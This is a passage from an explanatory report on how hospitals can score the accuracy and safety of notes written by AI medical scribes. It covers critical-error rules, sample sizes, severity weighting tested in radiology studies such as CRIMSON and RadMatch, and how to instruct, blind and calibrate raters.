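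The list of errors that trigger failure should also be short. AHDI's critical errors include replacing a brand name with the generic name, and few hospitals would want to reject a discharge summary for that. Since one rater's grade can fail a document, a second rater should confirm each critical error before the failure counts.

A scoring rule can't deduct marks for an error that the rater misses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in AI answers to medical questions, then had AI graders score the original and altered answers against the same checklists. On all three sets of questions, the most common result was a tie. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the checklists caught least often, although clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such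 errors could change a patient's care.

The graders missed errors mainly because the checklists rarely mentioned the fact that had changed. A clinician might have noticed the hundredfold dose, but such a checklist could mislead people too. A rater who works only from a list of facts the note should contain may tick them all and overlook a dangerous addition. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the graders caught 61.8% of treatment errors and 90.6% of invented evidence, but they also flagged genuine studies as invented. Raters should therefore check the document against the list and also read all of it for anything that could harm the patient.

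### What to report for a product

A hospital choosing a scribe needs to summarise the results of many documents. AHDI recommends averaging the scores of several reports, and one of its sample score sheets has room for eight. If five of the eight lose three points each for a wrong dose and the other three are perfect, the average is (5 × 97 + 3 × 100) ÷ 8 = 98.1. That is above the pass mark of 98, even though most of the documents fail. With a deduction of three points for a critical error, up to two thirds of the documents can contain one before the average fails.

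Rare errors are even easier to miss. If 199 notes are perfect and one contains an instruction to take ten times the right dose of methotrexate, a drug that can be fatal in overdose, the average score is 99.985. Even if an automatic failure rule sets that note's score to zero, the average is 99.5.

Here are three invented scribes, each tested on 200 notes, with three points for a critical error and one for any other:

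| | Scribe P | Scribe Q | Scribe R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser errors | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Critical errors | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Notes with a critical error | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average score | 99.40 | 99.64 | 99.64 |
| Share of notes with a critical error | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |

A hospital that sees only the average would reject Scribe P, the one scribe with no critical errors. Also reporting the number of critical errors corrects this but doesn't distinguish Q from R, which made four each. Q made one in each of four notes, while R made all four in one note, perhaps by copying in another patient's medication list. The share of notes with a critical error shows that Q put more patients at risk.

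That share is probably the best headline figure for safety, because a patient would want to know how likely their note is to contain a dangerous mistake. However, it depends on document length. If a scribe makes one critical error per 10,000 words on average, about 4% of its 400-word notes will contain one, compared with 18% of its 2,000-word discharge summaries. Hospitals should therefore compare products on the same consultations, or at least the same type of document. The number of critical errors is still worth reporting, since a note with four wrong drugs is worse than a note with one.

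Some recent evaluations already separate these figures. *TeleMedBench* reports separate pass rates for clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, flag safety-critical errors separately from their 1-to-5 scores, but they have not yet tested the rubric.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports omission and error rates alongside a score out of 100. Each criterion counts for 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, 0 if it omits the point, and −0.5 if it gets the point wrong. With ten criteria, an answer that meets nine and gets one wrong scores 85. An answer that meets eight, partly meets one and omits one also scores 85. Only the separate rates show that the first answer contains a false statement.

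### Which documents to check

Few hospitals can check every note, so the results depend on how they choose the sample. AHDI recommends random selection, in which every report has an equal chance of being chosen. Clinicians who pick the notes themselves may choose tidy ones or ones that annoyed them. Notes already flagged as doubtful should stay in the pool, because leaving them out would make the product look better than it is.

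For organisations without random-selection software, AHDI suggests the "5/3 method", which takes documents whose account or medical record number ends in 5 or 3 until the sample is large enough. This prevents people from choosing the documents they prefer, but it is not random. A patient usually keeps the same medical record number for years, so raters would never check the notes of patients whose numbers end in other digits. Stopping when the sample is full also favours notes from the start of the list. Using a spreadsheet to assign each note a random number avoids both problems.

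### How many documents to check

A sample without critical errors does not show that the product never makes them. If a share p of all notes contain a critical error, the chance that n randomly chosen notes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Notes checked without finding a critical error | Upper 95% limit for the share of notes with one |
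|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row comes from AHDI's sample worksheet, which covers 18 documents by one transcriptionist over three months. It records no critical errors and an accuracy of 99.8%, yet as many as 15% of that person's documents could contain a critical error. The worksheet also lists the share of lines reviewed, 1.24%, but the number of documents reviewed matters much more. If a hospital produces 500 notes a day and reviewers find no critical errors in a sample of 300, as many as five notes a day could still contain one.

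The calculation assumes that raters find every critical error. If they find only half, the upper limit doubles to about 6 ÷ n. It also assumes that the notes are independent, so the hospital learns less from 300 notes if they come from three doctors rather than a hundred.

When raters find a critical error, the hospital needs a range around the observed rate. Gladkoff and colleagues point out that the simplest formula for this range is unreliable for small samples and rare events, and that the Wilson interval does better. With one critical error in 300 notes, that interval runs from 0.06% to 1.9%.

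Manufacturers use a related method, statistical quality control, to decide whether to accept a large batch after checking a small sample. They calculate the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. Suppose a hospital checks 60 notes and accepts the scribe only if none has a critical error. A scribe that makes a critical error in 1 note in 20 would pass about 5% of the time, while one that makes a critical error in 1 note in 1,000 would fail about 6% of the time. But a scribe with a rate of 1 in 100 would pass 55% of the time, so a hospital that considers that rate unacceptable needs a larger sample.

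Lommel and colleagues recommend this method for samples under about 250 words, roughly one page, because they consider scores based on error counts too uncertain at that length. Chance affects the score of so short a text too much, and evaluators also disagree more about it. If a long document has five minor errors per 1,000 words, a 200-word excerpt will contain one on average, but 37% of such excerpts will contain none and 26% will contain two or more. The same document could therefore look perfect or poor depending on which excerpt is scored.

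Their warning does not apply to samples that cover the entire text. This matters for medical documents because many consultation notes are shorter than 250 words, and raters normally read them in full. If a 150-word note contains one wrong dose, a larger sample would not change that count. But the exception covers only the score of that note, and the hospital still needs many notes to judge the scribe that wrote it.

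Dividing deductions by length works poorly for very short notes, even when raters check them whole. A one-point misspelling in a 50-word note lowers the MQM score to 98, below the usual pass mark of 99, whereas the same misspelling in a 400-word note leaves it at 99.75. For long discharge summaries, raters who can't check everything should at least check the diagnoses, allergies, medication and follow-up in every document they sample, because a random page might contain none of these.

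## Whether severity weighting brings scores closer to clinicians' judgement

Raising the deduction for a wrong dose from 3 points to 25 can change which AI scribe scores highest, but showing that this scribe is the better product requires checking the scores against something outside the manual. The easiest check is to see whether careful clinicians also judge the documents that lose the most points to be the worst. Researchers can also plant dangerous errors in good documents and see whether the scores fall far enough. The most convincing evidence would be a link between low scores and harm, such as errors that clinicians signed without noticing or injuries to patients.

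Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where researchers have built AI reviewers that compare an AI-written report with a radiologist's. These tests can show whether weighting errors by severity brings scores closer to clinicians' judgement, but they show little about how people apply severity grades.

### How CRIMSON scores a chest X-ray report

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest of these tests in *CRIMSON*. Their AI reviewer, also called CRIMSON, lists the abnormal findings in both reports and weights each one using guidelines the team wrote with cardiothoracic radiologists.

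| Significance | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped under pressure around it |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | A lung nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | An extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

The weight depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 at age 75 but may have one of 0.5 at 25, when it is unusual. CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down.

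The score compares what the draft got right with what it should have contained:

Score = (credit for correct findings − weights of invented findings) ÷ total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report

A correct finding earns its weight, w. If the draft gets a detail wrong in a way that could change treatment, the credit falls to w² ÷ (w + 0.5). A perfect report scores 1, and a draft that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0. When the invented findings outweigh the credit by A, the score is −A ÷ (1 + A), which stays above −1.

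Suppose the radiologist reported a tension pneumothorax and a nodule, with a total weight of 1.5.

| AI-written draft | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports both correctly | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Puts the collapsed lung on the wrong side | (0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Misses the nodule | 1 ÷ 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Misses the collapsed lung | 0.5 ÷ 1.5 | 0.33 |

Missing the collapsed lung loses twice as many points as missing the nodule, although a plain count gives each draft one error. The deduction for reporting the collapsed lung on the wrong side is harder to defend. It is smaller than the deduction for missing the nodule, yet a doctor who trusted the draft might put a chest drain into the healthy side. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit because such a draft still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem, but this reasoning assumes that the radiologist will look at the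 image again.

Dividing by the total weight also has the same drawback as dividing deductions by document length. An omission lowers the score less when the patient is sicker. If this patient had three more actionable findings and the draft reported them all, it would score 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 despite missing the collapsed lung.

### Weighted and plain counts

Baharoon and colleagues tested the weights on ReXVal, a public dataset. According to the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* page, it has four candidate reports for each of 50 X-ray studies, and six radiologists marked the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each report. The four candidates are existing reports, each picked as a close match by a different similarity measure.

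Baharoon and colleagues compared the number of significant errors the radiologists found with CRIMSON's plain error count and with its weighted count, which adds up the error weights without dividing the total. The figures are Kendall's tau values with 95% confidence intervals. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure that picked the reports | Plain count | Weighted count |
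|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.78 (0.67–0.86) |
| BERTScore | 0.72 (0.62–0.80) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) |
| RadGraph | 0.73 (0.61–0.83) | 0.77 (0.67–0.85) |
| BLEU | 0.74 (0.61–0.84) | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) |

Weighting improved agreement slightly in all four sets. Ignoring ties, a rise from 0.73 to 0.78 means that about 89 of every 100 pairs of reports are in the radiologists' order instead of 86 or 87. The intervals overlap, but both counts come from the same reports, so the difference could still be real. Confirming it would require a direct test of the difference. The four sets also share the same 50 X-rays and the same radiologists, so they are not four independent confirmations. In the BLEU set, the plain count from GREEN, a rival AI reviewer, reached 0.80, higher than CRIMSON's weighted count, which suggests that finding the right errors may matter as much as weighting them.

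The bigger problem is that the comparison uses a count of the errors radiologists considered significant, so a missed tension pneumothorax and a missed nodule each count as one. The comparison therefore cannot show that an urgent finding deserves twice the weight of an actionable one, and a measure that gave both the same weight could match the count better. The improvement probably comes from CRIMSON giving little or no weight to errors that the radiologists considered insignificant. A manual that ignored those errors, with no other weighting, might improve just as much.

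*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier AI reviewer, had a similar problem. It graded each correction from 1 to 4 and added up the grades. This total reached 0.74 against the radiologists' counts for all 200 ReXVal reports, compared with 0.79 for GREEN's plain count. The intervals again overlap, and comparing against error counts favours a measure that also counts errors.

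### Radiologists' overall ratings

RadPref, a second test from the CRIMSON team, comes closer to testing overall judgement. It contains 100 reports written by radiologists, each paired with two drafts. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every draft from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the original). The differences between CRIMSON's scores for the two drafts followed the differences in ratings more closely than those from any other measure the team tried.

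The team also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which three radiologists agreed on how several drafts should rank. CRIMSON got all 30 right, and the next best measure, GREEN, got only ten. But the cases test features that the team built into CRIMSON. For example, three cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, and all the other measures failed them. In the three cases about severity weighting, three measures with no severity weights each got two right.

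*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), from a rival team, provides the missing comparison with an unweighted count. Its AI reviewer pairs up the findings in two reports and grades each difference as critical, urgent, notable or routine. On RadPref's ratings, RadMatch's unweighted count of all errors and CRIMSON's weighted score both had a tau of 0.64. CRIMSON did better on Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account (0.82 against 0.76). RadMatch's count also gave both drafts the same score in 26 of the 100 cases. Weights can help by separating drafts with equal error counts, even if they hardly improve the ranking otherwise.

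The two reviewers find different errors, so this comparison mixes the effects of weighting and detection. RadMatch's stored records allow a cleaner test, in which Corbière and colleagues recalculated its scores from the same errors, leaving out more of the lower grades each time. They compared the results with RadPref's ratings and with radiologists' counts of significant errors in 300 draft CT reports.

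| Errors counted | Agreement with overall ratings | Agreement with significant-error counts, CT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| All except routine | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Critical and urgent | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Critical only | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Leaving out routine errors brought the score closer to the radiologists' count of significant errors, as one would expect. Agreement with their overall ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.57, though that drop could be chance. Counting only critical errors gave the worst ranking of the drafts, probably because most drafts have none and tie at zero. That supports keeping lesser errors in the total. Because the test counts each grade of error either fully or not at all, it can't show whether a critical error should deduct three points or 25.

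### Why comparisons across patients flatter a score

Corbière and colleagues also tested RadMatch on RadEvalExpert, a set of 208 chest X-ray report sections with three AI-written drafts each. RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists' significant-error counts was 0.27 higher than CRIMSON's. When they compared only drafts for the same X-ray, the difference fell to 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.20).

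An invented example shows how this happens. Patient A's X-ray is nearly normal, and radiologists find no errors in the first draft report and one error in the second. Patient B's X-ray has ten abnormalities, and they find five errors in the first draft and seven in the second. A poor measure counts one and zero errors in A's drafts, and seven and five in B's, so it ranks the worse draft higher for both patients. Four of the six possible pairs compare a draft for A with a draft for B, and the measure ranks all four correctly. Its tau is therefore (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33, although it would mislead anyone choosing between two drafts for the same patient.

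Larger datasets make this problem worse. RadEvalExpert's 624 drafts form 194,376 pairs, of which only 624, or 0.3%, compare drafts for the same X-ray. A measure can therefore do well if it tracks how much there is to report for each patient. On ReXVal, a draft's word count correlates with the radiologists' total error count at a tau of 0.59, not far below the 0.65 for CRIMSON's score. On RadEvalExpert, the two are almost equal, at 0.24 for word count and 0.23 for CRIMSON.

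The comparison of CRIMSON's weighted and plain counts has this weakness because each of the four sets contains one report per X-ray, so every pair compares different patients. This benefits both counts, and the gap between them may well remain in a fairer test. But a hospital comparing scribes needs to know which of two notes on the same visit is better. RadPref's ratings are more relevant to that decision because each case compares two drafts for the same X-ray.

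### Telling dangerous errors from harmless differences

Severity weights can only help if errors are graded correctly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested AI models' grading on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. The second report contains a clinically significant error in half of the pairs and differs only in harmless ways in the rest, such as a synonym or a negligible change in a measurement. The models labelled each difference critical, significant or insignificant, and a report counted as dangerous if at least one difference was labelled critical or significant.

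| AI reviewer | Significant errors detected | Harmless differences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100% | 23.0% |

CRIMSON and FineRadScore produce scores instead of labels, so Lu and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best balanced the two columns on these same 400 pairs, which may make both look more accurate than they are. Most of the other models they tested resembled those in the last two rows, detecting nearly every real error but also penalising harmless wording. A high weight increases the points lost to such false alarms. If each one took off three points, more than half of the harmless reports would fall below a pass mark of 98 when scored by GPT-5.1.

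Asking the models for the errors first and the grades afterwards did not reliably help. GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless differences rose from 42.5% to 69.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 84% to 51%. The study also does not show how large the weights should be, because its result does not distinguish critical errors from significant ones. Its "critical" label covers contradictions within a report that destroy trust in it, a narrower category than errors that endanger the patient.

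Radiologists find this boundary difficult too. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant across 60 studies, three radiologists kept 75 at that rating and downgraded 25. For the 300 CT drafts, Corbière and colleagues had an AI model plant errors meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who read the drafts rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Anyone who tests a manual with planted errors should therefore have clinicians confirm that the errors are clinically significant before treating a small deduction as a failure of the weights.

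### Evidence from consultation notes

Chest X-ray reports are short and deal with a single image, so the radiology results may not carry over to consultation notes. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers' findings with clinicians' ratings of 1,446 real notes. The notes came from the AI scribe made by Suki, the researchers' employer. The AI reviewers measured how often each note had six kinds of fault, including omissions, unsupported statements and misplaced text. The researchers then put the six rates on a common scale and averaged them.

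Notes with more faults got lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15, so the faults account for about 2% of the variation in how the ratings rank the notes. By the AI reviewers' count, even notes with the top rating of 5 omitted about 21% of the facts, and about 6% of their sentences were unsupported. The ratings were optional and came from one site, and a busy clinician may give a 5 without checking the details. The average may also be a poor measure because it treats a misplaced sentence much like an invented one. The AI reviewers graded the consequence of each fault as low, medium or high, but the published average ignores those grades. The researchers could use them to test whether weighting by severity strengthens the correlation with clinicians' ratings.

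Gupta and colleagues also planted faults in 40 reference notes. Their AI reviewers found all 40 invented examination findings and 30 of 36 missing details, such as a dose or the side of the body. They found 109 of the 126 sentences planted in the wrong place, but only 13% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as misplaced in the original notes. Planted faults can be much easier to find than natural ones, so passing such a test is a minimum requirement for a scoring method.

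A checklist based on clinicians' complaints may predict their ratings better than a general list of faults. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist drawn from feedback on more than 21,000 consultations, which predicted ratings better than the checklists it was compared with. Some of the researchers work for the scribe company Abridge. The method is useful for learning what annoys clinicians, but they cannot complain about a wrong dose that they did not notice.

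To test severity weights on other medical texts, researchers could start with *MedVAL-Bench*, in which 12 physicians marked clinically significant errors in 840 AI-written texts from six kinds of task. If physicians also gave each text an overall rating, researchers could compare how closely weighted and plain error counts match those ratings.

### The missing link to harm

None of these studies links a deduction score to errors that clinicians failed to correct or to patients' outcomes. The nearest result concerns clinical decisions instead of documents. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that flags possible mistakes during a visit as green, yellow or red. Physicians who reviewed the visits found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of cases with a final green flag, 35.3% with yellow and 46.2% with red. Errors were more common when the flag was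 more severe, but these rates reflect physicians' opinions of the care, not patients' outcomes.

A hospital could study uncorrected errors without putting any patient at extra risk if it keeps the recordings, the AI-written drafts and the signed notes. Raters would score the drafts without seeing the signed versions. Other clinicians would then check the signed notes against the recordings, list the critical errors still in them and tell the patients' doctors straight away. If the weighted scores of the drafts predicted those remaining errors better than a plain count did, the hospital would have a reason to use the weights beyond clinicians' impressions. The study would need many notes, because if 2% of signed notes still contained a critical error, checking 1,000 would find only about 20 such notes.

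## Writing the instructions and training the raters

Points and pass marks apply only to the errors that raters record, and how many they record can depend heavily on how the manual words the task. Fox and colleagues tested this on 115 of the 565 notes in their census of three scribes. In those notes, the AI search had rated 1,295 candidate errors important enough to review. An AI model had already judged each candidate under a strict instruction. The same model then judged them all again under a lenient one, with the same notes, transcripts and settings.

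The strict instruction was to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" and to reject it when in doubt. Paraphrases, standard abbreviations, documentation conventions, justified inferences and clinically unimportant differences did not count as errors. The lenient instruction was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

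| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Upheld errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| Model 2, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Model 1, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

The full panel, which combines both models with a third to settle splits, produced the census figures.

The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more. For text under the wrong heading, the panel upheld 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A reviewer can nearly always defend a true fact in an odd place, but would still want it moved.

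The wording also affected the comparison between products. The strict panel upheld a share of candidates 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the share was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A hospital that scored one product with last year's manual and another with this year's could easily mistake a change in wording for a difference in quality.

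All these reviewers were AI models, so the size of the effect on clinicians has not been measured. The two instructions also differed in several ways, including how small a problem could be and still be flagged, and what to do when in doubt, so the experiment can't show which phrase mattered most. Even with identical instructions, Model 2 flagged twice as many notes as Model 1, which suggests that raters will need training as well as a good manual.

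Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in a preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, published the two error rates mentioned earlier for their own company's scribe. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. This gap does not measure the effect of wording, because people and software differ in much more than their instructions. Publishing both figures is still useful, because a buyer who saw only the 6.2% would not know how much it depended on the method.

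A hospital can get a similar range from one group of raters. The raters record everything they would want corrected and tick a box beside any error they are unsure about. The hospital then reports one total with the doubtful errors and one without.

### The order of work

The manual should take raters through each document in the same order:

1. **Read the source.** Listen to the recording or read the transcript before opening the draft, and list the facts the next clinician will need. A rater who has already seen "furosemide 20 mg", a perfectly ordinary dose, may not notice the doctor saying 40.
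2. **Search the draft.** Read all of it, then answer yes or no for each fact on the list.
3. **Classify each error** as an omission, an addition, a wrong output, or irrelevant or misplaced text. The class leads the rater to the right entry in the manual.
4. **Grade the harm.** The form should hide the running score at this point, because a rater who can see that one more critical error will fail the note may hesitate to record it.
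5. **Record the evidence.** Copy the words from the draft and from the source, with the time in the recording. For an omission, give the source's words and the section where the fact belonged.
6. **Deduct the points.** The form can look up the points and add them, which leaves less room for slips in arithmetic.

Some recordings will be hard to make out. Raters can follow AHDI's advice to transcriptionists, which is to play the passage faster and slower, look for the same information elsewhere in the document, check the patient's other records, and then ask a colleague. The advice rules out guessing, so a rater who still can't tell what was said should write "unclear".

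The yes-or-no answers in the second step may matter more than the list of facts. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues found that most of the improvement in AI reviewers' detection of omissions came from giving a separate verdict on each fact and applying a fixed rule to those verdicts. Clinicians may behave differently, but a form with a box for every fact takes little extra work and shows whether the rater considered each one.

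Raters also need to see the whole document. In one check on the census, a physician reviewed ten omissions that the AI panel had rejected, but saw only the relevant part of the note for eight of them. The physician could not judge two of the ten, and explained in one comment that doing so would require the full note.

For the fifth step, raters can cite the number of the rule they applied as the reference that AHDI asks for. A second rater can then see whether a disputed deduction comes from a misheard recording or a misread rule.

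### A sample entry for a wrong dose

AHDI's entry for medication errors covers an incorrect, inserted or omitted drug name, dose, schedule, route or unit. That is probably enough for checking a transcriptionist's work, but an AI scribe rewords what was said, so raters also need to know which changes in wording to accept.

Here is a fuller entry, which uses AHDI's point values with the three severity grades from the table of harm and likelihood:

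| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| **Name** | Wrong dose |
| **Definition** | The document gives a different amount, unit, frequency or route from the one the doctor last settled on. Record a missing dose as an omission and a drug that nobody mentioned as an addition. |
| **Severity rule** | Assume that nobody corrects the document. Start at critical. Choose moderate or minor only if you can explain in one sentence why this patient is unlikely to come to harm. |
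| **Points** | Critical 3, moderate 1, minor 0.25. Deduct once per document, and list every place where the dose appears. A critical error also fails the document once a second rater confirms it. |
| **Clear example** | The doctor says "40 milligrams every morning" and the note has "furosemide 20 mg every morning". This is critical and costs 3 points. |
| **Borderline example** | The doctor tells a healthy adult to take one or two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day. The note has "1 g up to four times a day". Record a wrong dose, because the note drops the lower option. It is minor, because the doctor also allowed the higher one, and costs 0.25 points. Grade it again if the patient has liver disease or a low body weight. |
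| **Counter-example** | The doctor says "two 20 milligram tablets every morning" and the note has "furosemide 40 mg every morning". The dose is the same, so there is no error. |

The borderline example is the most useful. Few raters need help with a halved dose, but they could reasonably disagree about whether to record the paracetamol, depending on how strict they are. The entry settles the matter with a small deduction. The counter-example is for raters who compare numbers without working out the total dose.

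The entry still needs a rule for unclear recordings. The census's physician author rejected only one verified finding, about a note that gave a reason and a time for stopping a medicine. That passage was marked as uncertain in the transcript, and the physician thought it too unclear to call the note's details a fabrication. A workable rule could start with doses. If the doctor could have said either 15 or 50, the rater writes "unclear", deducts nothing and asks the doctor to confirm the dose. If the answer is completely inaudible and the note gives a dose anyway, the rater records an addition, as with the aspirin allergy in the census.

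Other kinds of error may need more examples than wrong doses do. The strict panel in Fox and colleagues' census upheld 32.2% of candidate errors in doses and measured values, but only 5.2% of those involving text under the wrong heading and 4.5% of those involving plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A reviewer can check a number against the transcript, and deciding whether "we'll get an ECG" justifies "ECG performed" should be just as easy. Many cases are less obvious, such as when a doctor says "let's try" a new tablet without clearly prescribing it. Most of the manual's borderline examples should cover cases like these.

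### Searching for errors or checking flagged ones

Searching a whole document for errors is slow, and raters overlook some, such as a wrong dose. Software can search first and give the rater a list of possible errors to accept or reject. This changes the mistakes the rater is likely to make. The rater may accept a false alarm because it is worded confidently, or may not look for errors missing from the list.

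The clinicians who checked the census reviewed errors that had already been flagged. The physician author accepted 29 of 30, and the independent clinician accepted all 16. The errors may have been real, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with a flag.

Including candidates that the AI panel had rejected did not settle this. The panel had rated them important but rejected them under its strict instruction, so many were probably errors by an ordinary standard. Testing whether raters agree too readily requires flags that are definitely wrong. Before the exercise, two clinicians could prepare flags on correct statements that look like errors, such as "dyspnea on exertion" in the note of a patient who gets breathless on the stairs, or a 40 mg dose that the doctor gave as two 20 mg tablets. They would mix these with the software's real flags and some confirmed errors. Raters should know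 that some flags are wrong, but not how many or which.

The results allow a correction for agreeableness. If raters accept a share *a* of the software's flags, a share *s* of the confirmed errors and a share *f* of the planted non-errors, then:

Share of flags that are real errors = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

If raters accept 95% of the software's flags, all the confirmed errors and 40% of the planted non-errors, then (0.95 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 92%, of the flags are real. If they instead accept 90% of the planted non-errors, only half of the flags are real. Raters who accept everything provide no information, because s and f are equal and the formula divides by zero. The correction also assumes that the planted items are about as hard to judge as the software's own flags. If the planted non-errors are too obvious, raters will look more careful than they are.

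Checking flags can be slow. The independent clinician took 44 minutes to check 16. The flags that the clinician could settle from the note and the quoted evidence took less than 90 seconds each, but checking a missing diagnosis took almost 14 minutes because it required the entire transcript. In the census, about ten candidates per note went to the AI panel. At the clinician's average pace, checking them all would take nearly half an hour per note.

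Unaided searches have a different advantage, because two raters who search separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. They have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. The real total is probably higher, because raters are likely to miss the same errors, such as a wrong dose that looks plausible.

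A hospital can combine the two methods. Each rater first searches for errors unaided and submits the results, which the form locks. The rater then sees the software's flags and accepts or rejects them. The hospital can report the errors from each stage separately, so anyone comparing its figures with another hospital's can use the stage that matches the other hospital's method.

### Hiding who wrote the document

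A rater who distrusts AI may look harder for errors in a note that carries an AI scribe's name, and one who likes the product may be more forgiving. To prevent this, organisers can hide who or what wrote each note (blinding). NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits. Six blinded raters scored each note.

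Even with the product's name removed, its usual headings or phrasing can identify it. For the independent clinician's check of the census, Fox and colleagues removed product names and any sign of the panel's verdict, then gave every item the same layout. A program blocked the file's creation if it found any violation of these rules.

Blinding raters to authorship also requires documents from more than one kind of author. In *Assessing the ability of ChatGPT 4.0 in generating check-up reports* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three doctors graded 89 health reports without being told whether ChatGPT or a person had written them. ChatGPT had written all of them, so a doctor who guessed ChatGPT each time would always have been right. Including some reports by clinicians would have made the blinding more effective and provided a comparison.

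Organisers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the author of each note. With 20 notes by AI and 20 by clinicians, a rater who can't tell them apart will get about 20 right. Such a rater would get 30 or more right only about once in a thousand tries, so a score that high means the rater can still tell who wrote the notes.

Physicians who check drafts of their own visits cannot be blinded in this way. In the University of California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, they knew that an AI scribe had written every draft. They also knew things that no recording contains, such as what they saw when they examined the patient. They can therefore help when a rater has a question about the source, but a hospital comparing products should get its scores from people who were not at the visit.

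The order of the notes can also bias a comparison. A rater who scores Scribe X's note and then Scribe Y's note on the same visit knows the recording better the second time, so they may find more errors in Y's note. Organisers should vary the order so that each product comes first equally often.

### Practice rounds and second checks

Two raters can read the same rule and apply it differently without knowing. AHDI recommends two ways to keep auditors consistent. In a group review, a manager chooses three or four documents, and every auditor scores them without talking to the others. The manager compares the scores, discusses them with the group, writes up any inconsistencies and tracks whether they improve. Alternatively, one auditor reviews a set of documents in the course of ordinary work, another does a "validation review", and the original auditor reads the comments. The manager settles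 any remaining differences before the result goes to the transcriptionist.

A group review suits a practice round because everyone scores the same documents. But three or four ordinary notes may contain few of the errors that matter most. If one note in 20 has a critical error, four randomly chosen notes have only a 19% chance of including one. The organiser should therefore choose notes that cover each class of error, each severity grade and several borderline cases. These notes are for training and should not count towards any product's score.

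The second check works better for routine scoring, although AHDI does not specify whether the second auditor sees the first auditor's deductions. An auditor who sees them is checking errors already flagged and faces the same temptation to agree. Giving the second auditor an unmarked copy takes longer but shows what each finds independently.

After a practice round, the group should look at why scores differ as well as by how much. Suppose one rater deducts three points for a missing allergy and another deducts nothing. If the second rater didn't notice the omission, that rater needs to search more carefully. If the rater saw that the allergy was missing from the allergy section but accepted a mention in the history, the manual needs a clearer rule about whether information under another heading counts.

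Raters also need practice in grading severity. Both clinicians in the census checks graded findings with the same written definitions. The physician author gave four of 20 findings a higher grade than the AI model had, and the independent clinician gave three of 12 a lower one. The physician author may therefore be stricter, but the two clinicians graded different findings, so these results don't compare them directly.

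Once the group has changed the rules, raters should practise again on fresh notes, because they already know the answers for the old ones. They are likely to get faster with practice. The independent clinician took 31 minutes over the first eight flagged errors and 13 minutes over the next eight, though part of the difference came from the items.

### Settling disagreements

Even trained raters will disagree, so the manual needs a rule for who decides. Chen and colleagues held a practice round and a meeting to agree on how to apply the scale, then gave the final decision on any disputed grade to a senior doctor with more than ten years' experience in health check-ups. Letting one person decide is quick and produces a clear answer, but it makes the results depend on that person's views. If raters settle disputes by discussion instead, the most senior or confident person may still prevail,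 without anyone recording why.

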